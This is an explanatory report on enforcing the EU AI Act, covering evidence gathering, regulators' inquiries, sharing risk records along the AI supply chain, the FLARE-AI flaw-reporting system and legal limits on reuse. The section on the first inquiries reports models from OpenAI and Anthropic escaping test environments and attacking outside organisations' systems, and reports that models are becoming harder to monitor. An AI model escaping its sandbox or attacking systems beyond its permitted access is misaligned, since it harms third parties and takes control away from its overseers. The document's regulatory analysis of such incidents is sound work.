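Together, the log and the test can connect an individual to a fault. The log shows that version 4.2 ranked the complainant 61st, below the shortlist, and the test shows that this version tends to rank women lower. If the inspector can rerun the complainant's application with only the gender changed and it rises to 40th, that is strong evidence that the fault affected her.

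The AI Act requires the provider to examine its data for bias, test the system and reduce the risks it finds, but it sets no maximum difference between the shortlisting rates of men and women. A biased test result is therefore not automatically a breach, and the inspector has to connect it to one of these duties. Suppose the provider's file limits the difference to two percentage points, its own test found six, and it sold the tool anyway. That would be much stronger evidence of a breach than the inspector's test alone. If the provider has fully applied a harmonised standard, the authority also has to rebut the presumption that the system complies.

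Discrimination law has different requirements, which can be easier to satisfy. In most EU employment cases, a claimant only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer then has to prove there was none. The paired test might establish those facts, even if the provider's paperwork was perfect. So an equality body could win a case against the employer with records that would not support a fine against the provider under the AI Act.

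Regulation 2019/1020 also normally gives the company at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure against it. The Act does not set a standard of proof. This will depend on national law for national authorities and on the Court of Justice of the EU for the AI Office, whose fines the Court can cancel, reduce or increase.

Under Regulation 2019/1020, once one authority has formally decided that a product does not comply, authorities in other Member States must presume that it is non-compliant unless their own investigation concludes otherwise. A French decision against the same version of the ranking tool would give a Polish inspector that presumption, while newspaper articles would not. A knowledge base should therefore label formal decisions clearly and keep them apart from allegations.

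### The first inquiries under the Act

The first real cases concern general-purpose models, which come under different articles of the Act from high-risk systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

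OpenAI told the AI Office about its incident, but it is disputed whether it had to. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents, but Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that it is unclear how these provisions apply when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

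Herbosch argues that the OpenAI incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Lawyers, however, told reporters in October that the exemption puts testing outside the Act. The text partly supports both views. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as the temporary testing of an *AI system* for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to gather data. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well, which helps the companies. But the exemption covers only activity before release, so it gives them little protection if the escaped model was already on sale. It is also odd to treat an attack on another company's servers as research merely because it began in a laboratory. Lawmakers could settle the dispute by stating that the exemption ends when a test affects outsiders.

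The Commission has not waited for them:

- **31 July:** Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.
- **August:** The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as reported by Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.
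- **October:** OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, attributes this to Euronews.
- **November:** The Commission asked for more. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.
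- **Early December:** Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January, as Stanciuc recounts. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

These questions cover roughly what a good incident record should already contain: how many events occurred, where, and what the company changed afterwards. The Commission had a public disclosure by July but was still asking for these basic facts in November. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission pursues that argument, the escape would serve as a lead, and the case would depend on the companies' earlier risk documents.

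The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is looking at the same companies under consumer law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, so it might ask whether a company's public statements about safety matched its internal records. An incident could be relevant to that question even if no law required the company to report it.

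Both inquiries show that regulators ask for incident records early and may not be satisfied with a company's first voluntary account, though neither inquiry tests the high-risk rules.

### Staff and designated bodies

The AI Office is small for this work. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news service Agence Europe before the enforcement powers took effect, reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In August 2026, The Next Web put the unit that would use the new powers over advanced models at 36 people. That is roughly one person for each company that received an information request that month, and the Office has not yet opened any high-risk cases.

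The AI Office has some outside help. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) introduces a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who advise both the Office and national authorities. In October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies lost control of models. The Omnibus also lets the Office appoint external auditors and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. Under the Omnibus, the Office is to receive "adequate resources", but the amount is left to the EU's budget procedure.

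In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories point out that the strictest duties for advanced models rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims. The same applies to high-risk systems. Officials can search incident records to identify claims they should doubt, but someone still has to test those claims.

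National authorities will handle most high-risk cases, and their readiness is less certain. The Act required Member States to designate them by August 2025, but delays followed and helped to postpone the high-risk rules. When the AI Office gained its powers, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* warned that effective enforcement would also depend on Member States properly designating and resourcing these authorities. The release also announced a tool for people and businesses to report alleged infringements. Each credible complaint will add to inspectors' workload.

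Notified bodies present a similar problem. To avoid a shortage, the Omnibus lets bodies already approved under other product laws assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for Annex I products such as the surgical robot apply. To continue after that, these bodies will need full designation under the AI Act. If too few obtain it, authorities will have fewer independent test reports to consult when a product fails.

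A searchable knowledge base would help a small authority most at the start of a case, when it could remove duplicate reports and find related products. It would save less time later, when the authority has to test software and defend its findings in court. Authorities can share some of that later work. Article 74 allows them to propose joint investigations, with or without the Commission, into categories of high-risk system that present a serious risk in two or more Member States. If employers in five countries use the same ranking tool, one authority could run the paired test while another examines the training data.

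## Passing risk records between model makers, system providers and deployers

When a recruitment tool discriminates, several companies usually each hold part of the evidence. An authority can order each of them to hand over documents, but by then many applicants may have been unfairly rejected. The companies could find and fix the fault sooner if they shared what they knew.

### Why no company can explain the failure alone

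In an invented example set in 2029, a model maker sells access to a large language model over the internet. A small software company, the provider under the AI Act, has built a recruitment tool that uses the model to summarise job applications and scores each summary with its own formula. A hotel chain, the deployer, invites everyone who scores at least 70 to an interview. It has switched on an optional setting that gives extra weight to steady employment.

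In March, the model maker replaces version 5 of its model with version 6. Version 5 often left short career breaks out of its summaries, while version 6 mentions nearly all of them. The model maker considers this an improvement because the summaries are more complete. But female applicants are more likely than male applicants to have had career breaks, mostly to look after children, and the hotel chain's setting now takes points off for those breaks. The share of women invited to interview falls from 20% in February to 12% in April, while the share of men stays at about 20%.

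| Company | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | When the version changed; how it trained and tested both versions; whether other customers have complained | That the summaries affect who gets an interview; how the formula scores them |
| Tool company | The instructions it gives the model; the formula; the results of its own tests with version 5 | Why the summaries changed; which applicants are women |
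| Hotel chain | Its settings; which applicants are women; whom it invited; who complained | That the model changed; how a career break affects the score |

The hotel chain can see the gap but cannot explain it. The tool company has not changed its own code, so it may find nothing wrong there. To identify the cause, someone has to score February's applications again with each combination of model version and setting:

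| Women invited to interview | Setting off | Setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | 20% | 20% |
| Version 6 | 20% | 12% |

The gap appears only when the tool uses version 6 and the setting is on. Testing this requires the hotel chain's applications, the tool company's formula and access to version 5. If the model maker has shut down version 5, nobody can run the full comparison.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes the same division of knowledge more generally. Customers know how a component behaves in a particular use, while suppliers know about its updates and newly discovered risks. The paper also argues for limits on suppliers' duties. The think tank CERRE published it in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which may have an interest in such limits.

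### What suppliers must tell their customers

The model maker's duty to inform the tool company is already in force, but Articles 13, 25 and 26 will apply to recruitment tools only from 2 December 2027. Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build AI systems on those models. *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the versions of relevant software, and the type and origin of the training data.

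Annex XII does not specifically list known failures or the results of bias tests. The documentation that authorities can request from model makers includes methods for detecting bias, so the AI Office could learn of a problem that the tool company never hears about. The tool company still has grounds to ask for this information, because Article 53 requires documentation that gives it a good understanding of the model's limitations. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice (published by artificialintelligenceact.eu) also accept that the documentation should help system providers comply with the Act.

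Even good documentation might not have prevented the hotel chain's problem. A note that version 6 writes more complete summaries would have been true but sounded harmless. The tool company needed to test the new version with its own formula and all the optional settings before it switched.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act in turn requires the tool company to give the hotel chain complete, correct and clear instructions for use. Besides performance figures and known risks, the instructions must explain how people should oversee the system and, where relevant, how the hotel chain can collect, store and interpret its logs. If the tool company measured its performance figures with version 5 of the model, they may be wrong once version 6 arrives. The new version could even amount to a substantial modification that requires another conformity assessment, but the tool company cannot judge this unless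 it knows that the model has changed.

The most useful instruction for the hotel chain would be to compare the interview rates of women and men after every update. Employers have to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions, so they might never make this comparison if the instructions leave it out.

### What employers must report back

The hotel chain's duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, become stricter as the problem becomes more serious:

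- Where relevant, it must tell the tool company what it learns from monitoring.
- If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the tool company or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must also stop using the tool.
- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the tool company, and then any importer or distributor and the authority.

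The hotel chain must also tell applicants that it uses the tool, so their complaints may be the first sign of a fault.

Employers may supply some of the data for the tool company's post-market monitoring under Article 72. But the Act does not entitle the company to all the data it might want from them, so the company should specify what it needs in its contracts. Monthly totals of the women and men who applied and who got interviews would be enough to show the fall from 20% to 12%, and the hotel chain could send these totals without naming anyone.

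Such totals are even more useful when the tool company can compare several employers. If the rate for women fell at twelve customers that had all switched on the same setting, the company would know to investigate that setting.

Neither Article 26 nor Article 72 requires anyone to tell the model maker. Schnurr points out that suppliers also have no separate duty to help when a provider investigates a serious incident under Article 73. The model maker's help therefore depends mainly on Article 25.

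### Agreements between suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the tool company and the model maker to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the tool company needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies this covers, so the duty clearly applies to the model maker. For this supply chain, a useful agreement would include:

- notice before a new model version replaces the old one, with a description of how its behaviour differs
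- access to the old version for several months afterwards
- relevant logs from the model maker's servers if the tool company suspects a risk
- prompt warnings about incidents that other customers have connected to the model

Schnurr proposes similar warnings and access to logs. He would also let suppliers refuse requests unrelated to a specific duty under the Act, and require more information from suppliers whose components have more influence on the system's risks. Basing the requirement on influence seems fair. The model writes every summary that the tool scores, so its maker should answer detailed questions, while the company that hosts the tool's login page should have to answer very few.

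**Article 25(2)** covers companies that turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. Suppose the hotel chain cancelled its subscription and told a general chatbot to rank applicants instead. The chain would then become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would have to cooperate. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this includes providing sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

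The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the hotel chain with a provider's duties but no right to this help. That is reasonable if the chatbot company does not want employers to use its product this way, but harder to defend if its sales staff advertise the chatbot to recruiters.

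Article 25(4) contains no such opt-out, but Schnurr recommends allowing one for component suppliers too. The opt-out would not protect a supplier that had a contract concerning the high-risk system and whose conduct, such as its marketing, showed that it knew of and accepted this use. A small tool company would have difficulty proving what a large supplier knew.

The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement. The Official Journal of the European Union shows that it added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the list of infringements that carry the Act's 3% fine. Previously, the penalty depended on national law. The new entry has two weaknesses:

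- The duty to make a written agreement binds both sides. An authority could in theory fine the tool company because a much larger supplier refused to sign, although it would presumably take the refusal into account.
- The entry refers to "providers and operators". The definitions reproduced by Osborne Clarke include model makers but not companies that only supply training data or cloud storage, so these suppliers may escape the fine.

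#### Open-source components

The duty to make an agreement does not apply to tools, services, processes and components that developers make public under a free and open-source licence. If the tool company uses a free program to extract text from PDF files, and the program garbles names written with unusual accents, its developers have no duty to help, so the tool company has to find the fault itself. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page encourages such developers to publish standard documentation, such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose and limits.

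Open-source general-purpose models do not benefit from this exception. But Article 53 exempts the makers of many of these models from providing the Annex XII documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risks. A company that downloads such a model may therefore need a written agreement with its maker, even though the maker has no contact with the company and does not have to give it this documentation. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 25, which could settle whether the model's licence counts as a written agreement.

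#### Longer supply chains

The tool company might buy access to the model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model maker. Schnurr compares two ways of passing information in this case. The tool company could make an agreement with every supplier, including those it has never dealt with, or each company could ask its direct supplier, which would then ask its own.

Schnurr prefers the second method because companies can build on contracts they already have. This method is more practical, but Article 25(4) barely addresses agreements further up the chain. He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. The tool company would then get the model maker's help only if the cloud company had secured it in its own contract.

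Risk records are even harder to get from services that a system contacts while it is running. If the hiring tool looked up applicants' former employers with a search engine, the search company might not know that its results affected hiring, and would be unlikely to sign an agreement covering that use. The tool company should at least store the results it used, because the same search may return something different a month later.

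### Practical obstacles

#### Versions and identifiers

Hosted models can change without visible sign. If the tool company's software always requests the "latest" version, its records may not show when version 6 replaced version 5. The tool company can avoid this by recording the exact model version with every summary.

Reports from outsiders often lack the same detail. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told the researchers that to repair a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to free text. An identifier shared by all three companies would help, because the hotel chain knows only the name of the recruitment tool and the model maker may know only a customer account.

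#### Logs

Employers must keep only the logs under their control, and they may delete those after six months. The model's own logs may be on the servers of the model maker or a cloud company. Schnurr notes that a provider using a model over the internet typically has no access to those logs.

Companies may also struggle to use the logs they do have. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that mid-market companies usually have retention policies but often cannot show that these cover the AI systems in question. The simplest remedy is a trial run in which the hotel chain asks for the complete record of one application and checks which parts arrive.

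#### Bargaining power and cost

A tool company with 15 employees will probably have to accept a large model maker's standard terms. Those terms might let the model maker replace a model at short notice, even though the tool company needs weeks to test the new version. The threat of a fine gives the tool company a better argument for changing the terms, but it may still need the model more than the model maker needs its business.

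Suppliers are reasonably concerned about the work of answering customers' questions. If 2,000 customers each sent a model maker 50 questions, it would have 100,000 to answer and could miss urgent ones about real harm. Schnurr recommends publishing general information once, stating which version it applies to, and keeping private exchanges for sensitive or specific matters. He also warns that suppliers might stop selling to providers of high-risk systems if the suppliers' duties are unclear or excessive.

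Standard contract terms could help both sides, and the Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary ones, which must be free of charge. They would save a small company legal fees and give it a standard to cite when a supplier's own terms offer less. Because the terms are voluntary, they will have most effect if public bodies and large employers insist on them when they buy software.

#### Blame and lost customers

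Each company has a reason not to report a problem. The hotel chain may fear a discrimination claim, and the tool company may fear losing its other customers. The model maker and the hotel chain can also blame each other with some justification, because both the model and the hotel chain's setting contributed to the problem. An early report would therefore be more useful if it recorded the versions and settings involved than if it only tried to establish who was at fault.

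Competition similarly limits sharing between model makers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to notify every affected developer often has to fill in a separate form for each.

### Reaching everyone who uses a faulty component

Suppose an outside researcher discovers the problem with version 6, and 200 recruitment tools use that version. A warning could reach the affected employers in four steps:

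1. The model maker confirms the flaw and warns its direct customers, including cloud companies that resell access.
2. The cloud companies warn the tool companies that buy the model from them.
3. Each tool company tests whether its own product is affected.
4. Tool companies whose products are affected warn the employers and tell them what to change.

Only the last step, from provider to deployer, has a clear basis in the high-risk rules. Under Article 20, a provider that finds its system does not comply must correct it and, where applicable, inform deployers. The earlier steps depend mostly on contracts, and they work only if each company keeps an up-to-date list of which customers use each version.

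The third step matters because many tools will be unaffected. A tool that ignores career breaks can use version 6 without this problem, so its customers do not need an alarming message. The warning should therefore describe when the fault appears and include a test that recipients can run. Software security already has a standard message format, VEX, in which a supplier states whether a known flaw affects its product. Companies could use something similar for discrimination, although the answer would more often depend on the customer's settings.

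### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an open-source system for writing one flaw report and sending it to several organisations. Longpre and colleagues designed it after finding that existing forms differed greatly in length and scope. OpenAI's form for security flaws had seven fields, while the research organisation MITRE's had 53. Only three of the 12 existing systems allowed anonymous reports. Three of the four model developers' forms accepted only vulnerabilities, so the hotel chain's problem would probably have been out of scope.

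FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. A reporter first answers three questions: whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the reporter receives guidance on contacting the right authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

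The system then produces a report in JSON-LD, a format that can store the three-part statements of a knowledge graph. Reporters can download the report without leaving a copy on the server, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. If the report names a model, the software suggests the organisations most likely to need it. Longpre and colleagues say several recipients have committed to connecting their own systems.

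The evidence so far concerns the design of the form. Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including security researchers who used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. Participants identified unclear terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, and the team corrected these. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. The test users were also specialists, so their experience is weak evidence of whether a hotel's personnel manager could complete the form.

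For the recruitment tool, the main gap is that FLARE-AI could send the report to the model maker and the AI Incident Database but would not automatically identify which 200 tools use version 6. Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws that spread through supply chains to future work. FLARE-AI also does not prepare reports for regulators, so the tool company would still have to submit its own.

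FLARE-AI will work well only if recipients read the reports, respond to them and pass them on to their customers. It also needs safeguards, because a report about an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker. A useful trial would compare how many affected companies receive a warning, and how quickly, when a flaw is reported through FLARE-AI and when it is reported only to the developer.

### An information-sharing centre

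Banking and several other industries have information sharing and analysis centres, where members exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. Among its priorities, building trusted systems for sharing incidents and threat information ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. These rankings reflect expert judgement about what should help and do not show that an existing centre has reduced harm.

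A centre that deals only with security would probably reject the hotel chain's case, because nobody attacked the system. Schnurr proposes a broader industry hub for AI incidents, modelled on those in aviation and cybersecurity. It could build on existing databases and use standard reports. A broader hub would suit high-risk systems better, since many of their failures involve discrimination or poor performance.

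Such a centre would need a small staff to check reports, combine duplicates and write warnings that other companies can act on. It could leave out company names. For example, it could warn members that a recruitment tool using version 6 and rewarding steady employment had invited 40% fewer women to interview, and attach the test that revealed the problem. Other tool companies could then check their own products without learning which hotel chain was involved.

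The centre would also have to admit small companies at a price they can afford. If only large model makers could join, the 15-person tool company would still have to wait for its supplier to pass on the warning. Members would need a reason to report their own failures as well as read about other members' failures. One option is to make prompt reporting a condition of membership, with clear rules on who may see each report and for what purpose.

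## Legal limits on sharing and reusing records

Even a well-run information-sharing centre could not circulate everything its members know, because EU law protects trade secrets, personal data and police operations. EU law also restricts what authorities may do with records they obtained for a particular purpose. A record can also become evidence against the company that wrote it, which gives companies a reason to write less.

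### Confidentiality and trade secrets

Article 78 of the AI Act binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act. According to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, they must protect intellectual property and trade secrets (including source code), inspections and audits, public security, legal proceedings and classified information. Equality bodies that obtain records through a market surveillance authority have the same duty. An inspector who learns how many points a ranking tool deducts for a career break therefore cannot copy the formula into a public database.

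The inspector may still be able to publish that the tool ranks women lower, because that fact does not reveal the formula. Article 78 also leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings. It does not stop a journalist from publishing the same fact after learning it elsewhere.

Authorities must delete a company's data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it, which is a less obvious obstacle for a knowledge base. An authority that wants to compare cases over ten years should therefore write its own short record of the version, fault and repair before it deletes the company's files. Otherwise the evidence may be lost, since the employer may already have deleted its logs.

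Before giving confidential information to a regulator outside the EU, the Commission and Member States must also have an arrangement with it that guarantees adequate confidentiality. An EU authority investigating a robot sold in the EU and the United States would need such an arrangement before sharing confidential information from its file with the Food and Drug Administration.

The Trade Secrets Directive separately protects companies' information if it has commercial value because it is secret and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula clearly qualifies. A company might argue that a bad test result does too, because it would lose customers if the result were published, but that argument is weaker when the result shows unlawful discrimination. The directive makes exceptions for freedom of expression, for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest, for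 workers who inform their representatives, and for other legally recognised legitimate interests. Article 78 of the AI Act refers to these exceptions. Anyone relying on an exception may still have to defend doing so in court, so a small database might remove an accurate entry to avoid the legal costs.

### Personal data

Incident files often contain the personal data that the law protects most strictly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of data on health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent. Using data on criminal convictions requires official control or specific legal authorisation. Neither restriction covers gender, so an employer can compare the interview rates of men and women much more easily than those of ethnic groups.

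The AI Omnibus allows some of these comparisons through Article 4a, the bias-testing exception described in the courier example. The exception covers both deployers and providers, but the text in the Official Journal of the European Union bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data and requires the company to delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. The hotel chain in the earlier example could calculate interview rates for each ethnic group and send the tool company the percentages if they identified nobody, but it could not send the applicants' individual records.

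An inspector who arrives after the bias has been corrected may find that the data behind the bias test is gone. The company should at least keep the test method, the group sizes and the results. It is also unclear whether an authority counts as an "other party" under Article 4a. It would be odd if the article denied authorities access, since other articles give them access to data sets.

Deleting names is often not enough to take a record outside data protection law. If an incident record gives a patient's age, operation and hospital, a neighbour might recognise the patient. Replacing the name with a code leaves the data personal for anyone who can reverse the code. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the Court of Justice of the EU held that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to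 identify the person. The same file could therefore be personal data at the hospital and anonymous at a research institute, depending on what other information the institute holds.

The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for research and statistics, subject to safeguards, and national laws make exceptions for journalism. Public incident databases can probably rely on these provisions to some extent because they summarise news coverage. A database built from hospital or court files would have a weaker claim to them.

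### Security flaws and police systems

Security researchers usually use coordinated disclosure to keep details of an unrepaired flaw from attackers. The finder tells the maker first and publishes after a repair or an agreed date. Most discrimination faults do not need this delay, because knowing that a hiring tool penalises career breaks does not help anyone hack it, and applicants benefit from hearing about the fault early.

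People who find flaws may need legal protection too, because testing someone else's software can breach its terms of use or laws against hacking. Longpre and colleagues describe "safe harbour" provisions that protect researchers who act in good faith and report responsibly. The AI Act gives independent researchers no such protection, so whether they are protected depends on national law and each company's policy.

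Police and border systems have stricter rules. When authorities exchange confidential information about the biometric, law enforcement or migration systems they use, and disclosing it would endanger public or national security, Article 78 requires anyone who wants to disclose it to consult the supplying authority and the deployer first. Their consent is not required. The exchange must also exclude sensitive operational data, meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. For example, a Polish inspector could learn from a French colleague that a face recognition system often misidentifies women, but not which suspects the French police were looking for.

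If the police developed the system themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises. The market surveillance authority can see it immediately or obtain a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it. A central knowledge base could hold little more than a note that the documentation exists and whom to contact about it.

### Information shared between competitors

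Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans companies from restricting competition through agreements or coordinated conduct, and fines can reach 10% of a company's turnover. Exchanging information can be enough to break the ban, especially if the information concerns future prices or commercial plans.

Competition law should rarely prevent companies from exchanging safety warnings. Suppose two makers of recruitment tools tell each other that version 6 of a language model disadvantages people with career breaks, and share the test that revealed it. Neither learns anything about the other's prices. The legal risk grows if they also share customer names, sales figures or the launch date of a repaired product. An agreement to stop buying from the model maker until it fixes the fault could also count as an unlawful boycott, even if each company had good reason to stop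 on its own.

Article 101 allows some restrictive agreements that benefit consumers and go no further than necessary, but the companies have to prove that theirs qualifies. It is simpler to leave the warnings to the centre's staff, who can keep commercial details from other members.

### Reuse by authorities

An authority may not be able to use a record from one case in another. The AI Office may use information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. Recital 32 of the Omnibus adds that authorities need the company's agreement to use information from an AI Act case to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse. Recitals explain a law and do not create duties by themselves, but this one is consistent with the binding limit in Article 75a.

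The AI Office might obtain test records suggesting that an AI feature in a very large online platform also breaches the Digital Services Act. The Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act against such platforms, but its Digital Services Act team could not use the records without the platform's consent. The company would have little reason to consent if the records were damaging.

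The limit is less severe than it seems, because officials who learn of a concern through consultation could request the records again under their own powers. Recital 32 lets the Digital Services Act team ask for the AI Office's opinion on an earlier risk assessment, and calls for the authorities to exchange views regularly. In a 1992 competition case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use information from the Commission's requests as evidence, but did not have to ignore it when deciding whether to open their own case. Nobody has tested whether this reasoning extends to the AI Act.

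Companies have a fair argument for the limit. They answer under threat of a fine, after the AI Office has told them the purpose of the request, and might answer more cautiously if any other authority could use the reply. The drawback for the public is duplicated requests and delay.

Article 77 lets equality bodies obtain records for their own mandates, which usually come from discrimination law. If the AI Office supervises the provider, passing its records to an equality body is probably a purpose of the AI Act, because Article 77 is part of the Act. But Article 75a does not mention such transfers, and a company accused of discrimination could challenge the use of its answers.

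### The company's right to see the file

When an AI Office investigation may lead to a finding of non-compliance, Article 75d entitles the company to see the Office's file, so that it can challenge errors and look for evidence in its favour. Access is through "negotiated disclosure", with protection for business secrets. If the parties cannot agree on the terms, the Office decides. The company cannot see the Office's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities.

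A file may contain secrets of several other companies. The file on the hotel chain's recruitment tool, for example, might include the model maker's test results and complaints from rival employers. One solution is to let only the tool company's outside lawyers and technical experts read these documents, and forbid them to pass on the details. The Commission may adopt detailed rules for the AI Act, and could model them on the European Union's existing rules on file access in Digital Services Act cases.

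Critics think such arrangements can weaken a company's defence, because its own engineers may be best able to spot a mistake in a test. PYMNTS reports similar concerns about bringing the digital laws' procedures into competition cases, where companies have been able to review both incriminating and favourable evidence. The critics' objection is strongest when the case depends on a document that only outsiders may read. A summary of the test method and results, without the rival's name, would often be enough for the engineers to check the test.

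Disclosure is riskier for whistleblowers, because an internal email may identify its sender even after the Office removes the name, for example if only three engineers knew about the test it describes. Article 75d protects confidential information, but it also lets the Office disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement. Article 87 applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of AI Act infringements. The directive generally forbids revealing a whistleblower's identity without consent, but it allows necessary and proportionate disclosure in investigations and court cases. The safest course is for the Office to treat the email as a lead and demand records of the test from the company, so that it never has to use the email as evidence.

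The directive's protection also has a gap for near misses, because Article 87 concerns infringements and an engineer may want to report a danger that breaks no rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be risky without being illegal. It also notes that extending protection to contractors and other outsiders would improve accountability but require extra reporting channels.

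The public has much weaker access to the case file than the company under investigation. According to a document published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission refused a request for a document in the file of its Digital Services Act investigation of X, relying on a general presumption of confidentiality taken from competition cases. Journalists who ask for documents from an open AI Act case will probably get the same response.

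### Records as evidence against their makers

#### Product liability

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, will make it easier for injured people to obtain a company's records. It applies to products, including software, that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. If a surgical robot of this kind injures a patient, a claim could develop as follows:

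1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the surgeon's notes.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. This could include test results and its copies of incident reports.
3. The court protects any trade secrets in those documents, for example by limiting who may read them.
4. If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise.

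A manufacturer cannot keep a report out of court just because the authority must keep its own copy confidential. Destroying or withholding records is also risky. Even if the manufacturer discloses them, a court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A public record of the same fault in another company's similar robot would make this much harder to prove. The directive also requires courts to consider any recall when they decide whether a product was defective. This is fair to patients but may make manufacturers hesitate to announce recalls.

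The directive compensates for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data not used professionally. It does not cover discrimination alone, so a rejected job applicant cannot normally use its disclosure rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue for breaches of it. In 2012 the Court of Justice held in *Meister* that EU discrimination law did not entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, though a court could take a refusal to provide any information into account.

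A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems in a wider range of claims. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also discusses harm during testing, before a product reaches the market. For hiring tools, new rules would matter mainly if they covered discrimination and gave applicants access to evidence.

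#### Defamation

Editors of public databases can face defamation claims over what they write about others. The law varies between countries, but in many of them an editor who repeats a false accusation can be liable even if a newspaper published it first. A title such as "Hiring tool discriminates against women" is riskier than one that attributes the allegation to a named lawsuit. The OECD monitor's machine-written summaries need particular care, because a model could drop the word "alleged".

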